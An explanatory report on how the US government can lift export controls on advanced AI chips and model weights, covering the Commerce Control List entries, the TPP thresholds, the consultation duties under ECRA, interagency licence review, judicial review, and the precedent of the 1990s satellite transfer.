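# Removing AI Chips and Model Weights from Export Control Lists Without Interagency Review

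## How AI chips and model weights come under export control, and the ways a control can be lifted

An export control list covers goods, software and technology that exporters may not send to certain countries without a government licence. The main American list for dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) is the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes this list and publishes it as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022 the list has included the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. From January 2025 until November 2026 it also included the weights of certain models. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can copy and send them as a file.

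The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can remove items from the export control list as well as add them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets it change the regulations without advance notice or public comment. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China, took effect this way on the day it was published. The power to skip notice and comment does not settle whether BIS must consult the departments that deal with defence, foreign affairs, energy and intelligence before it removes an item.

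Each entry on the list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter after it gives the kind of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). The entry also includes a technical description, the reasons for the control and any standing exceptions. An exporter matches the product to a description, then checks the destination against the reasons for control to find out whether the shipment needs a licence. Most commercial products match no description. BIS classifies these as EAR99, and they can go to most places without a licence, though BIS can still block a sale because of the buyer or the intended use.

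### The agencies that take part

BIS writes the rules and issues the licences, but a 1995 executive order gives the State, Defense and Energy Departments the right to review applications. State also keeps the US Munitions List, which covers military items, under a separate statute, the Arms Export Control Act. Energy contributes nuclear expertise, and the intelligence agencies supply information about buyers and about goods diverted to unauthorised users.

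The White House also helps shape the rules themselves. The National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, coordinates the departments. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, reviews significant draft rules and collects comments from other agencies. Commerce sent that office a draft chip rule in late February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, and the draft later disappeared from the regulatory tracking system without explanation.

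These arrangements are looser than they look on paper. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on Chinese and other foreign companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Treasury does not usually review export licences. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign that the agencies had split over whether to issue the rule at all. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), allows the Secretary of Commerce to add countries to the licence requirement "in consultation with" either the Secretary of State or the president's national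 security adviser. The clause does not name Defense or Energy.

The review of licence applications, in which Defense, State and Energy examine particular sales, is separate from the review of rules. If BIS takes an item off the control list, exporters stop applying for licences to sell it, and the other departments no longer see later sales or have a say in them. A department that never saw the draft rule would then have no second chance to object.

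### The entries for chips and model weights

BIS created the chip entries in October 2022, as it recalled in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). ECCN 3A090 covers high-performance chips and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The agency's stated fear was that China would use the chips for military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the original technical criteria with simpler ones, and these rest mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

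TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, then add a third) the chip can in theory perform each second. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. BIS adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest result. BIS uses the chip's speed on dense data, not the faster speed manufacturers often advertise for sparse data, where the chip can skip zeros.

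The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 150 MacTOPS at 16 bits (2 × 150 × 16) or 300 MacTOPS at 8 bits (2 × 300 × 8). A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. It extends the controls to small but efficient chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) combines the two measures as follows.

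| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and meets none of the four descriptions. If the die were shrunk to 300 square millimetres, the density would rise to about 6.7 and the chip would fall under paragraph a.2, although it would compute no faster.

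Nvidia's H100 and H200, two widely used AI chips, are far above the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals the maximum computing power of about 750 chips of either model. That is roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, more than three times the threshold, and corresponds to about 500 MacTOPS at 16 bits (2 × 500 × 16). The two chips score alike because the H200 improves on the H100 in memory, which TPP does not measure.

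A note to the entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, which exempts many ordinary graphics cards. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor.

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changes what 3A090 covers, it also changes the scope of several other controls. A server falls under 4A090 because of the chip inside it. In 2023, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to other entries to mark products that contain a 3A090 chip, and its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms the link. The November 2026 restrictions on data centres apply to the same family of items.

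ECCN 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

The countries for which exporters need a licence have changed several times. The 2022 rule covered China. In 2023, BIS extended the requirement to three of its groups of countries of concern, D:1, D:4 and D:5 (China is in D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo). In January 2025, BIS extended it to the whole world. In November 2026, BIS narrowed it to the three groups plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

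### How a control loosens

BIS has several ways to relax a control, and some leave a much plainer mark on the regulations than others.

The plainest way to lift a control is to delete its entry from the list, a change anyone can see by comparing the old text with the new. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS deleted 4E091, the entry for model weights, in November 2026. Even so, a deletion can be easy to miss. This one was part of a long rule about remote access to chips, and the agency's opening summary of that rule mentions the repeal of an earlier regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, but not model weights.

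Raising a threshold keeps the entry on the control list but moves some products out of it. The new number appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, but readers must know which products fall between the old and new numbers to understand the effect. In January 2026, BIS chose a TPP of 21,000 as one of the ceilings below which it would treat chip sales to China more leniently. If it had also replaced the 4,800 threshold in paragraph a.1 of 3A090 with that number, the H200, with a TPP of about 16,000, would no longer meet a.1.

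It would still need a licence, though, because paragraph a.2 applies from a TPP of 1,600 upwards to any chip with a density of 5.92 or more. To get under that density, a chip with the H200's computing power would need more than about 2,700 square millimetres of logic die (16,000 ÷ 5.92). The H200 has a single logic die, and chipmakers can print only about 860 square millimetres in one exposure. BIS would therefore have to change a.2 as well, for instance by raising its 1,600 to 21,000. After that the H200 would be outside 3A090 altogether, since the two b paragraphs stop just below a density of 5.92 and the H200 is far denser than that. Two edited numbers would free the chip, and the servers built around it would drop out of 4A090 too. No entry would have disappeared. (The result would be odd, because some weaker and less dense chips would stay under paragraph b while the H200 went free.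 A careful drafter would rewrite that paragraph too.)

Under a licence exception, the item stays on the list and still needs a licence in principle, but the regulations give advance permission for shipments that meet stated conditions, so the exporter does not apply. BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing in 2023. In the January 2025 text, it was open to paragraph a chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were not for data centres, and to paragraph b chips that were for data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule added further exceptions, which BIS removed in November 2026. An exception with few conditions could open nearly as much trade as a deletion, and the other departments would see just as few applications. Shortening the list of countries to which exports need a licence has a similar effect for the countries removed, as BIS did when it gave up the worldwide requirement.

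Softening the licence review policy makes approval more likely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the standard it will apply to licence applications: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review with no presumption either way. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to China and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips going to China from denial to case-by-case review, without changing 3A090. Exporters must still apply under such a policy, and BIS says it decides together with "reviewing agencies", which the rule does not name. This makes a large difference to the other departments, because they can still argue against a given shipment, even if they may be overruled.

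Classification concerns a single product. Companies normally work out for themselves which entry, if any, covers what they sell, but they can ask BIS for a ruling. Classifying a chip under 3A090 is mostly arithmetic, but the exclusion for chips below 4,800 also requires judgement about whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centres. That judgement can depend on brochures and sales plans as much as on engineering. If BIS accepts that such a chip is for gamers, the chip falls outside the entry without any change to the text of the list. BIS sends the ruling to the company that asked and publishes no notice of it in the Federal Register.

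BIS can also announce that it will not enforce a rule, which leaves the text of the regulations unchanged. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes how Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the source of the control on model weights. Commerce announced this plan in May 2025 but did not remove the rule's text until November 2026. During those eighteen months, as Pillsbury, another law firm, observed, companies had to judge the risk of not complying for themselves.

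Of these steps, only deleting an entry and rewriting it to exclude an item are removals in the strict sense. An exception, a more lenient review policy or a promise not to enforce leaves the item on the list, and a classification amounts to a finding that the product was never on it. A legal duty to consult other departments about what the list contains may therefore not apply to steps that leave the list unchanged, even when they allow the same chips to be exported.

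### No foreign agreement to undo

Many entries on the Commerce Control List come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty governments that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member then writes into its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its formula for measuring computer performance to carry out an agreement that the members had reached in December 2005 (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) brought a year's agreements into the American list by revising entries that BIS controls for national security reasons.

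By contrast, the January 2025 text of the AI chip entry lists regional stability and anti-terrorism as reasons for control, but not national security in the regulations' technical sense. BIS also treated the chip controls as unilateral. When a member of Congress passed on a complaint in 2023 that foreign products would replace American ones, BIS replied that it shared "concerns about imposing unilateral controls" and would keep them as focused as possible.

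So the United States could drop 3A090 without breaking any Wassenaar commitment or needing another government's consent. Some chips and computers would still fall under older entries, including Wassenaar ones, because of other features such as encryption. Several of these entries contain ".z" paragraphs. But nothing in those entries depends on how well a chip trains AI models. If BIS decides to lift the control on that capability, only American law or other parts of the American government could check the decision.

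## What US law requires before Commerce removes an item from its list

The Secretary of Commerce must consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments about what the Commerce Control List contains, but does not need their agreement to remove an item. If the Secretary skips the consultation, a court is unlikely to intervene. These conclusions come from several provisions of ECRA, the 2018 export control statute, and from two executive orders.

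### The duty to consult

The central provision is 50 U.S.C. § 4813(a), part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). In it, Congress directed the Secretary of Commerce to do sixteen things "on behalf of the President" and "in consultation with" the secretaries of state, defense and energy. The first is to "establish and maintain a list" of controlled items. Maintaining a list includes removing items, so the duty to consult covers removals as well as additions.

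Congress required Commerce to consult Defense, which means asking for its view before deciding, but not to obtain its concurrence, or agreement. Congress did not define consultation, and the section does not set a minimum time for Defense to reply, require the exchange to be in writing, or specify what Commerce must do if Defense objects. A phone call the day before publication might be enough, but a call after the Secretary had signed the rule would be hard to describe as consultation.

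The sentence is also ambiguous. After the three departments, it adds the heads of other federal agencies "as appropriate". If that phrase applies to the whole series, the Secretary could decide that consulting Defense was not appropriate. It more likely applies only to the other agencies. In section 4823, Congress named the same three departments and put a comma before "as appropriate", which makes the phrase cover all three. Section 4813(a) has no such comma. The missing comma is weak evidence, but the narrow reading also explains why Congress named the three departments, since naming them would have no effect if the Secretary could choose whom to consult.

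The statute is less clear about whether every change needs its own consultation. The stronger reading is that it does, because keeping a list consists of adding, changing and deleting entries, and talks about other matters are not consultation on a particular change. The text does not require that reading, however. Congress attached the duty to keeping the list, which is a continuing job, so BIS could argue that it meets Defense regularly about chip controls and that these meetings satisfy the duty, even if a particular removal never came up.

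The duty to consult covers more than removals from the list. The consultation clause introduces all sixteen powers and applies to each, including the powers to require licences and to create exceptions to licence requirements. Commerce must therefore consult the other departments in the same way when it writes a broad licence exception as when it deletes an entry. It is less clear whether the duty covers a decision not to enforce a rule, since none of the sixteen paragraphs mentions such a decision.

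### Criteria, procedures and single products

Section 4814 of the U.S. Code uses stronger language. It requires the President to rely on Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to, among other things, "review and approve" the criteria for adding items to the list and removing them, as well as "an interagency procedure" for amending it.

However, these officials approve only the general criteria and the procedure. If they agreed that BIS may drop a chip once foreign makers sell an equivalent in large numbers, BIS could later decide by itself that some Chinese chip meets the test. Section 4814 would not require BIS to take that decision back to Defense, though the approved procedure might if the officials had included such a step. The section does not require anyone to publish the criteria or the procedure, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether BIS has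 followed them. Congress also listed the criteria and the procedure among the section's "purposes" and told the President to rely on the officials "as appropriate", which leaves a president considerable room to decide whose approval to seek.

Section 4814 is also the only one of these provisions that names the Director of National Intelligence. Under section 4813(a), the Secretary may consult an intelligence agency about a particular removal as one of the "other" agencies, but is not directly required to do so.

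The rule is weaker still when Commerce classifies a single product. Under section 4823 of the U.S. Code, Commerce must consult the other three departments about an item only if all four "mutually determine" that it is significant enough to warrant consultation, so Commerce can avoid the duty by withholding its agreement.

An audit from before ECRA gives some idea of what can happen when Commerce decides for itself which classifications to share with other agencies. *Export Controls* (2002), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined four years of requests from companies asking how Commerce controlled their products. The National Security Council had issued guidance in 1996 on when Commerce should refer such requests to State and Defense, after Commerce classified missile technology that belonged under State's control and the technology reached China.

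Commerce completed 12,457 requests in fiscal years 1998 to 2001 and referred 40 of them, or about one in 310. Of the 40, the departments agreed that 12 involved items under State's control and 9 involved items under Commerce's. Another 18 needed further review to settle which department had jurisdiction, and the company withdrew the last one. Nine of 40 is a low share for Commerce, although it presumably referred the requests it already had doubts about.

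GAO also found 253 requests that appeared to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral but that Commerce had not referred. This figure does not count misclassified products. In 212 of the cases, Commerce had returned the request unclassified and told the company either that State controlled the item or that State should decide. GAO objected that Commerce had not informed State. Another 37 requests involved categories that appeared on both departments' lists, and the last 4 involved items with military uses, military origins or unclear jurisdiction.

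GAO did not give a total for actual mistakes but reported "several instances", including some involving night vision equipment and products for analysing missile flight tests. In another case, Commerce's classification let a company ship explosive detectors to most countries without a licence. State heard about this from a competitor that had been applying to State for licences to export the same devices.

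Commerce denied that it had misclassified anything and disputed that it should have referred the 253 requests. Its officials told the auditors that they had enough experience to classify products alone and that more referrals would slow them down. They had some reason to worry about delay, since the regulations gave them 14 days and they were already taking a median of 39. State's process for settling jurisdiction, which involved all three departments, took a median of 118 days, though the limit was 95.

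Consulting another department matters because departments often disagree. In the same process, Commerce and Defense disagreed in 35 per cent of the cases where both gave State a recommendation. That figure may not apply to chips, because GAO was studying the boundary between military and dual-use goods, and classifying a chip under 3A090 depends much more on arithmetic. But about two-thirds of the classifications Commerce issued covered products that needed no licence for most destinations. For those products, classification could be the only point at which State or Defense might learn of the exports. The same would largely be true of a chip removed from 3A090.

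### Missing safeguards and notice to Congress

ECRA does not require a vote on removals, give other departments a right to block them, set a deadline for comments or require a record of the consultation. Congress appears to have omitted these provisions deliberately, or at least knowingly, because it included several of them for other decisions in the same statute.

ECRA does not set up an interagency committee to decide which items BIS controls. Section 4822(c) allows a committee of the departments to decide licence disputes by majority vote, but only those over jet engine technology, commercial communication satellites and what Congress called "emerging or foundational technology". For the munitions list, GAO noted that State needed Defense's concurrence to determine which items belonged under its control. Moloney (2025) explains that a committee of several agencies decides each case for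 the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign buyers that face special restrictions.

Section 4813(c) of the U.S. Code also requires State and Commerce to notify three congressional committees at least 30 days before BIS issues certain licences for countries that support terrorism. The notice must analyse how the export would affect the country's military capabilities and the balance of forces in its region.

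The notice requirement for changing the regulations is much less demanding. Section 4821(c) requires the President to notify the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee "in advance" of any proposed amendment to the EAR and to explain its intent and rationale. The section doesn't specify a number of days, so notice on the morning of publication would satisfy the text. It doesn't let the committees block the amendment, and the explanation doesn't have to cover whether Commerce asked Defense or what Defense replied. The section doesn't require notice to the armed services and intelligence committees, which might be the most interested in Defense's answer.

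Notifying Congress is still the one duty in ECRA that clearly applies to every removal made by rule. A committee that learns of a removal beforehand can ask the Defense Department for its view. If the notice comes too late for that, Congress must rely on later reports. Section 4824 requires the Secretary to summarise each fiscal year's regulatory changes by the following 31 December. BIS deleted the entry for model weights in November 2026, which falls in the fiscal year ending in September 2027, so the summary covering that change is not due until 31 December 2027.

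### Whether the duty binds the President

Section 4812 of the U.S. Code gives the President the power to control exports, and the Secretary exercises it on the President's behalf. Section 4813(a) places the duty to consult on the Secretary, and the Act has no matching requirement for the President to consult Defense before changing the list.

A president who wants to remove a chip from the list could do so in two ways. The first is to order the Secretary to remove it. The Secretary would still be maintaining the list, so the text of section 4813(a) would still require consultation, but the other departments would be commenting on a decision the President had already made. The second is to issue an order that itself amends the regulations. Section 4813(a) would then bind no one, and only section 4814's instruction to rely on the departments "as appropriate" would remain. Either route would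 still require notice to the two committees, because section 4821(c) expressly assigns that duty to the President.

The first route has an older precedent. A 1977 executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, delegated the powers of an earlier export statute to the Secretary of Commerce and stated that the President could "at any time" give the Secretary specific directives on their use. Congress has since repealed most of the law that followed that statute, so the order proves little about ECRA. But it does show that presidents have long treated the Secretary's export powers as subject to their instructions.

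Presidents can also create consultation duties. In September 2024, President Biden delegated powers under a separate law, the No Technology for Terror Act, and directed Commerce to consult State and Treasury when using them. A later president can withdraw that kind of duty with another memorandum, but only Congress can repeal the duty in section 4813(a).

Section 4812 limits the President's freedom by requiring the President to control exports to carry out the policies that Congress listed in the Act. A president who emptied the list would have difficulty showing compliance. Removing one entry would be easier to defend, because Congress left the choice of items to the executive.

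### The licence process that a removal ends

The 1995 order that lets State, Defense and Energy review licence applications is Executive Order 12981. It contains the most detailed rules on interagency review and sets out what happens when the departments disagree:

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Commerce asks for missing facts and refers the application | 9 |
| Review | State, Defense and Energy each recommend approval or denial | 30 |
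| Operating Committee | A chair appointed by Commerce decides after considering the recommendations | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Officials at assistant secretary level vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | The four cabinet secretaries vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The President decides | 5 to appeal |

The days in the table add up to 90, which is the order's limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. Some delays, such as checks on a foreign buyer, don't count toward the limit.

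A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulations that support them. If it sends no such recommendation within 30 days, the order treats it as having no objection. Commerce has the advantage in the first round of disagreement because the chair of the Operating Committee decides, even if every other department is opposed. For satellites and certain jet engine technology, the majority decides instead. Commerce can lose on appeal because it has one of four votes on the advisory committee and one of four on the board. A department that loses at the board can still take the case to the President.

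The CIA's Nonproliferation Center has a nonvoting seat on the two lower committees, and the Director of Central Intelligence has one on the board.

This procedure gives Defense real influence over a shipment of chips, but no comparable way to contest a decision to stop requiring licences for those chips. The order allows the board to look at "other export control matters" as appropriate, so the secretaries could discuss a removal there, but they have no duty to do so and the order contains no right of appeal against a change to the list. Congress stated in section 4814(c) that the administration of export controls should be consistent with the order's procedures for licence applications, but only as a "sense of Congress", an expression of opinion without legal force.

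A removal ends these referrals unless another control still requires a licence. If an exporter applies when no licence is required, the order directs Commerce to return the application within nine days. The removal also ends an assessment that ECRA itself requires as part of the licensing procedure. Section 4815(d) of the U.S. Code calls for an assessment of how a proposed export would affect the American defence industry, and for denial if the harm would be significant.

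### White House review of draft rules

A removal made by rule may also need White House review. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, gives the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs the power to review significant draft rules. Among other grounds, a rule is significant if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it would interfere with something another agency has planned. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods, so it covers BIS's dual-use rules.

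In practice, this may be Defense's best chance to see a removal beforehand. The office can delay a rule while Commerce answers the other departments' comments. If Commerce and the office cannot agree, the President or the Vice President decides.

The White House still runs this review for its own purposes. The office decides which draft rules are significant and can waive review of the significant ones. No department can veto a draft. To remove an item quickly, the White House could circulate the draft only briefly, or only to officials who already favoured the change. If BIS loosens a control without a rule, for instance by classifying one company's product, there may be no draft to circulate. Like Executive Order 12981, the 1993 order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

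### What a court could do

People who object to a federal rule usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to propose most rules and take public comments. Courts can strike down rules that are arbitrary or that an agency adopted without following the required procedure. A claim that Commerce failed to consult other agencies would ordinarily be promising, but 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) exempts nearly everything Commerce does under ECRA from both the Act's rulemaking requirements and its chapter on judicial review.

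The exclusion does not cover section 552 of title 5, the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist or a rival company could still request the records of a consultation, although the government may withhold classified papers and internal advice. The exclusion also does not mention the Congressional Review Act, so Congress could still cancel a new rule by passing a resolution. The President can veto that resolution, and would have a strong reason to if the removal had been the President's idea.

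The remaining claim available in court is that an agency has acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, made this claim against Commerce after the department put it on the Entity List in 2020 over forced labour, which the company denied. Changji argued that ECRA allowed such listings for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, found that the company was unlikely to win and upheld the refusal to suspend its listing.

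The court applied a three-part test. Any bar on judicial review must be implied, not express; there must be no other way to get the claim reviewed; and the agency must plainly have exceeded its powers, contrary to a "specific prohibition" that is "clear and mandatory". Changji failed the third part because section 4813(a) ends with a general power to take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and the court held that listing human rights abusers was well within that power. The court added that judges owe the executive extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

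A company or group complaining about a missing consultation would have a somewhat better case than Changji did. The general power that defeated Changji is the last of the sixteen in section 4813(a), so the duty to consult applies to it too, and Commerce could not avoid consulting by relying on it. *Leedom v. Kyne*, the 1958 Supreme Court decision behind the doctrine, would also help somewhat, because it too involved an agency that had failed to ask people whom Congress had told it to ask. A statute had forbidden the federal labour board to place professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board did so without holding a vote, and the Court allowed a suit.

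But the labour statute barred the board from acting unless the vote had taken place. Section 4813(a) is an instruction to keep a list in consultation with others, and it does not state that a change made without consultation is invalid. A court would have to infer that prohibition, and Katsas treated such inferences as weak evidence when Congress had not spoken directly.

A challenger would also have difficulty proving that BIS failed to consult. If Defense and Commerce disagreed about whether a meeting counted as consultation, the court would have to examine the facts, but the *Changji* judgment limits this type of review to violations apparent on the face of the decision. A challenger would have the strongest case if BIS openly admitted that it had consulted nobody. If the rule's introduction mentioned consultation in a single sentence, a judge would probably inquire no further. Showing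 that BIS had ignored the interagency procedure approved under section 4814 would not help much either. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim at all, and an unpublished procedure would be an even weaker basis.

The Supreme Court has since made ultra vires claims harder to win. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a local business sued over a federal licence to store nuclear waste in the west of the state. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they could not challenge the licence because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. The majority also rejected their fallback ultra vires claim, which it considered an ordinary dispute about statutory authority under another name. Both this judgment and *Changji* repeat an earlier judge's comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt that is unlikely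 to succeed.

Part of the reasoning in *NRC v. Texas* would not apply to export controls. The Court stressed that Texas and the business had another way to get judicial review, by trying to join the licensing proceeding and appealing if the agency refused. ECRA gives opponents of a removal no such route. But the Court also wrote that ultra vires review is unavailable where a statute forecloses all other forms of review, and government lawyers could argue that section 4821(a) does this. The appeals court in *Changji* read the section more narrowly, as barring only suits under the Administrative Procedure Act. Farah (2025) reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts thought *NRC v. Texas* could limit ultra vires review of executive action more generally.

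In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies when a statute is ambiguous, but this probably does little to help anyone challenging a removal. Although the *Changji* court had used that practice as a point of comparison, *NRC v. Texas* left the demanding test for ultra vires claims in place in 2025.

All of this would matter only if someone had standing to sue. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Supreme Court decided *NRC v. Texas* based on who counts as a party under the nuclear licensing statutes, so the case does not settle who would have standing to challenge an export rule.

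Loosening a control is harder to challenge in court than tightening one, because exporters can easily show an injury when they lose sales but they gain from a looser control. The people who might lose are mostly citizens worried about a stronger Chinese military, and courts tend to treat such fears as too general and speculative to support a lawsuit. The Defense Department has the clearest grievance, but it can't realistically sue Commerce because the Justice Department represents both and the President can settle their dispute. Individual members of Congress rarely have standing to sue the executive for ignoring a statute.

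The remaining potential plaintiffs are businesses and perhaps the states. A chipmaker could point to lost sales if its weaker product stayed on the list while a rival's stronger chip was removed. An American cloud company could do the same if it faced new competition from Chinese firms using the chips. These injuries would be real, but the companies would be asking a court to protect their market share by enforcing a duty that Congress created for national security. Courts did hear state governments' challenge to the removal of files for 3D-printed guns from the munitions list, but the states sued under different rules.

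Even a successful suit might come too late. A court could restore the old entry and so control future sales, but it could not recall chips that had already left the country. The problem is worse with model weights, because the buyer can copy the file.

### A higher chip threshold, from draft to court

To see how these checks fit together, suppose BIS drafts a rule that would free Nvidia's H200 from 3A090 by raising the TPP thresholds in paragraphs a.1 and a.2 from 4,800 and 1,600, respectively, to 21,000. The Secretary approves it without asking Defense.

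The Secretary has probably violated section 4813(a) at this point, even if officials from State and Energy have seen the draft, because Congress named Defense separately. BIS's best argument would be that it regularly discusses chips with Defense. BIS may also have violated section 4814, depending on the approved criteria and procedure, which the public may never have seen. Section 4823 does not help Defense, because BIS is rewriting a list entry, not classifying a product.

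The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, since unrestricted sales of the H200 to China would easily exceed $100 million a year. If the office circulates the draft as usual, Defense finds out and can object. The objection may delay the rule or reach the President, who can tell Commerce to drop the rule or proceed. If the office waives its review, or the White House wants the rule published by the end of the week, Defense may not find out until the press reports it.

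On the morning of publication, the White House sends the two congressional committees a short explanation. There is no public comment period, and the rule can take effect the same day. Once it does, an exporter with an order for H200 chips from an ordinary Chinese data-centre company no longer needs a licence under 3A090. Executive Order 12981 would have given Defense 30 days to examine the licence application and three levels of appeal if Commerce wanted to approve it. Now there is no application to examine, unless another entry covers the chip or BIS restricts the buyer or use.

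Defense can still ask the President to reverse the change. Congress can hold hearings, pass a law or try to cancel the rule, though the President would probably veto a law or a cancellation. An American competitor can sue, but it would have to persuade a judge that an instruction to keep a list "in consultation with" Defense clearly prohibits changing the list without consulting Defense. The government would reply that the text contains no such prohibition, that the judge should defer to it on national security, and that the President approved the rule anyway. Based on court decisions so far, the government would probably win, and the threshold would stay at 21,000 even though the Secretary had broken the law in setting it.

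## Commercial satellites, 1992–2014: a transfer that Congress reversed

In the 1990s two presidents moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Control List. Both moves followed long interagency reviews, unlike the hypothetical chip rule, which the Defense Department would never see. Congress nevertheless reversed the transfer by statute in 1998 and did not let a president try again until 2013.

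The satellites stayed under export control after the transfers. Exporters still needed a licence, and the Defense Department still saw applications. The transfers therefore loosened controls less than removing a chip from 3A090 would.

### The first half moves, 1990–1992

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush vetoed an export control bill that would, among other things, have moved all communications satellites to Commerce Department control. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce under President Clinton, told a Senate committee in September 1998 that the veto had nothing to do with satellites and that both houses of Congress passed the satellite provision again in 1992 (*Reinsch 9/17 Remarks on Satellite Export Controls*). No other country at the time treated communications satellites as munitions.

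Bush instead ordered State to take dual-use items off its list unless doing so would endanger significant national security interests. State ran the review with Defense, Commerce and other agencies from December 1990 to April 1992. A working group picked nine features that made a satellite militarily sensitive, which a January 1997 GAO report listed. They included resistance to jamming, certain encryption devices, protection against the radiation of a nuclear explosion, and "crosslinks", which pass data from one satellite to another without a ground station. Satellites that exceeded set limits on any of the nine stayed under State's control. The rest, about half of all commercial satellites, moved to Commerce in October 1992.

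In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on China for sending missile equipment to Pakistan. Kan (2003) records in *China*, a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, that the President then accepted a reading of the sanctions under which two satellites on Commerce's list could be exported and five on State's could not. This gave manufacturers good reason to want the satellites still on State's list moved to Commerce's.

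### The dispute of 1995 and the President's decision

In April 1995 C. Michael Armstrong of Hughes, one of the main satellite makers, met Secretary of State Warren Christopher to discuss the satellites. Clinton had chosen Armstrong four months earlier to head the President's Export Council, a group of business advisers. Also in April, State formed another working group, with members from Defense, Commerce, NASA and the intelligence agencies, to see whether it could draw the nine limits more narrowly.

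The group reported in October. Christopher refused to give up the remaining satellites but approved a plan to narrow State's share of them. In testimony of September 1998, GAO called the plan consistent with the group's findings. Gerth and Sanger (1998), in *How Chinese Won Rights to Launch Satellites for U.S.*, date Christopher's classified order to 9 October.

State and Defense worried less about the satellites themselves than about the work of fitting them to a rocket. The same know-how can make a ballistic missile more accurate and reliable, and planning a launch takes years of meetings at which an engineer may explain too much. Commerce replied that the satellites were for commercial customers and so were not munitions. It also thought the nine limits were out of date. Reinsch pointed out that satellite telephone networks now needed crosslinks, and that as satellites became lighter the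 same engine accelerated them faster, which could turn a civilian model into a munition on paper. (The TPP thresholds for chips can go stale in much the same way.)

Commerce appealed to the National Security Council and the President. In December 1995, while the appeal was under discussion, Clinton signed Executive Order 12981 on licence review. GAO described the order as a key part of those discussions, so Defense's current say over chip sales comes partly from the satellite dispute. On 12 March 1996 Clinton approved a memo from his deputy national security adviser, Samuel Berger, that reversed Christopher's decision. The White House announced the transfer two days later, and the two departments issued the rules in October and November.

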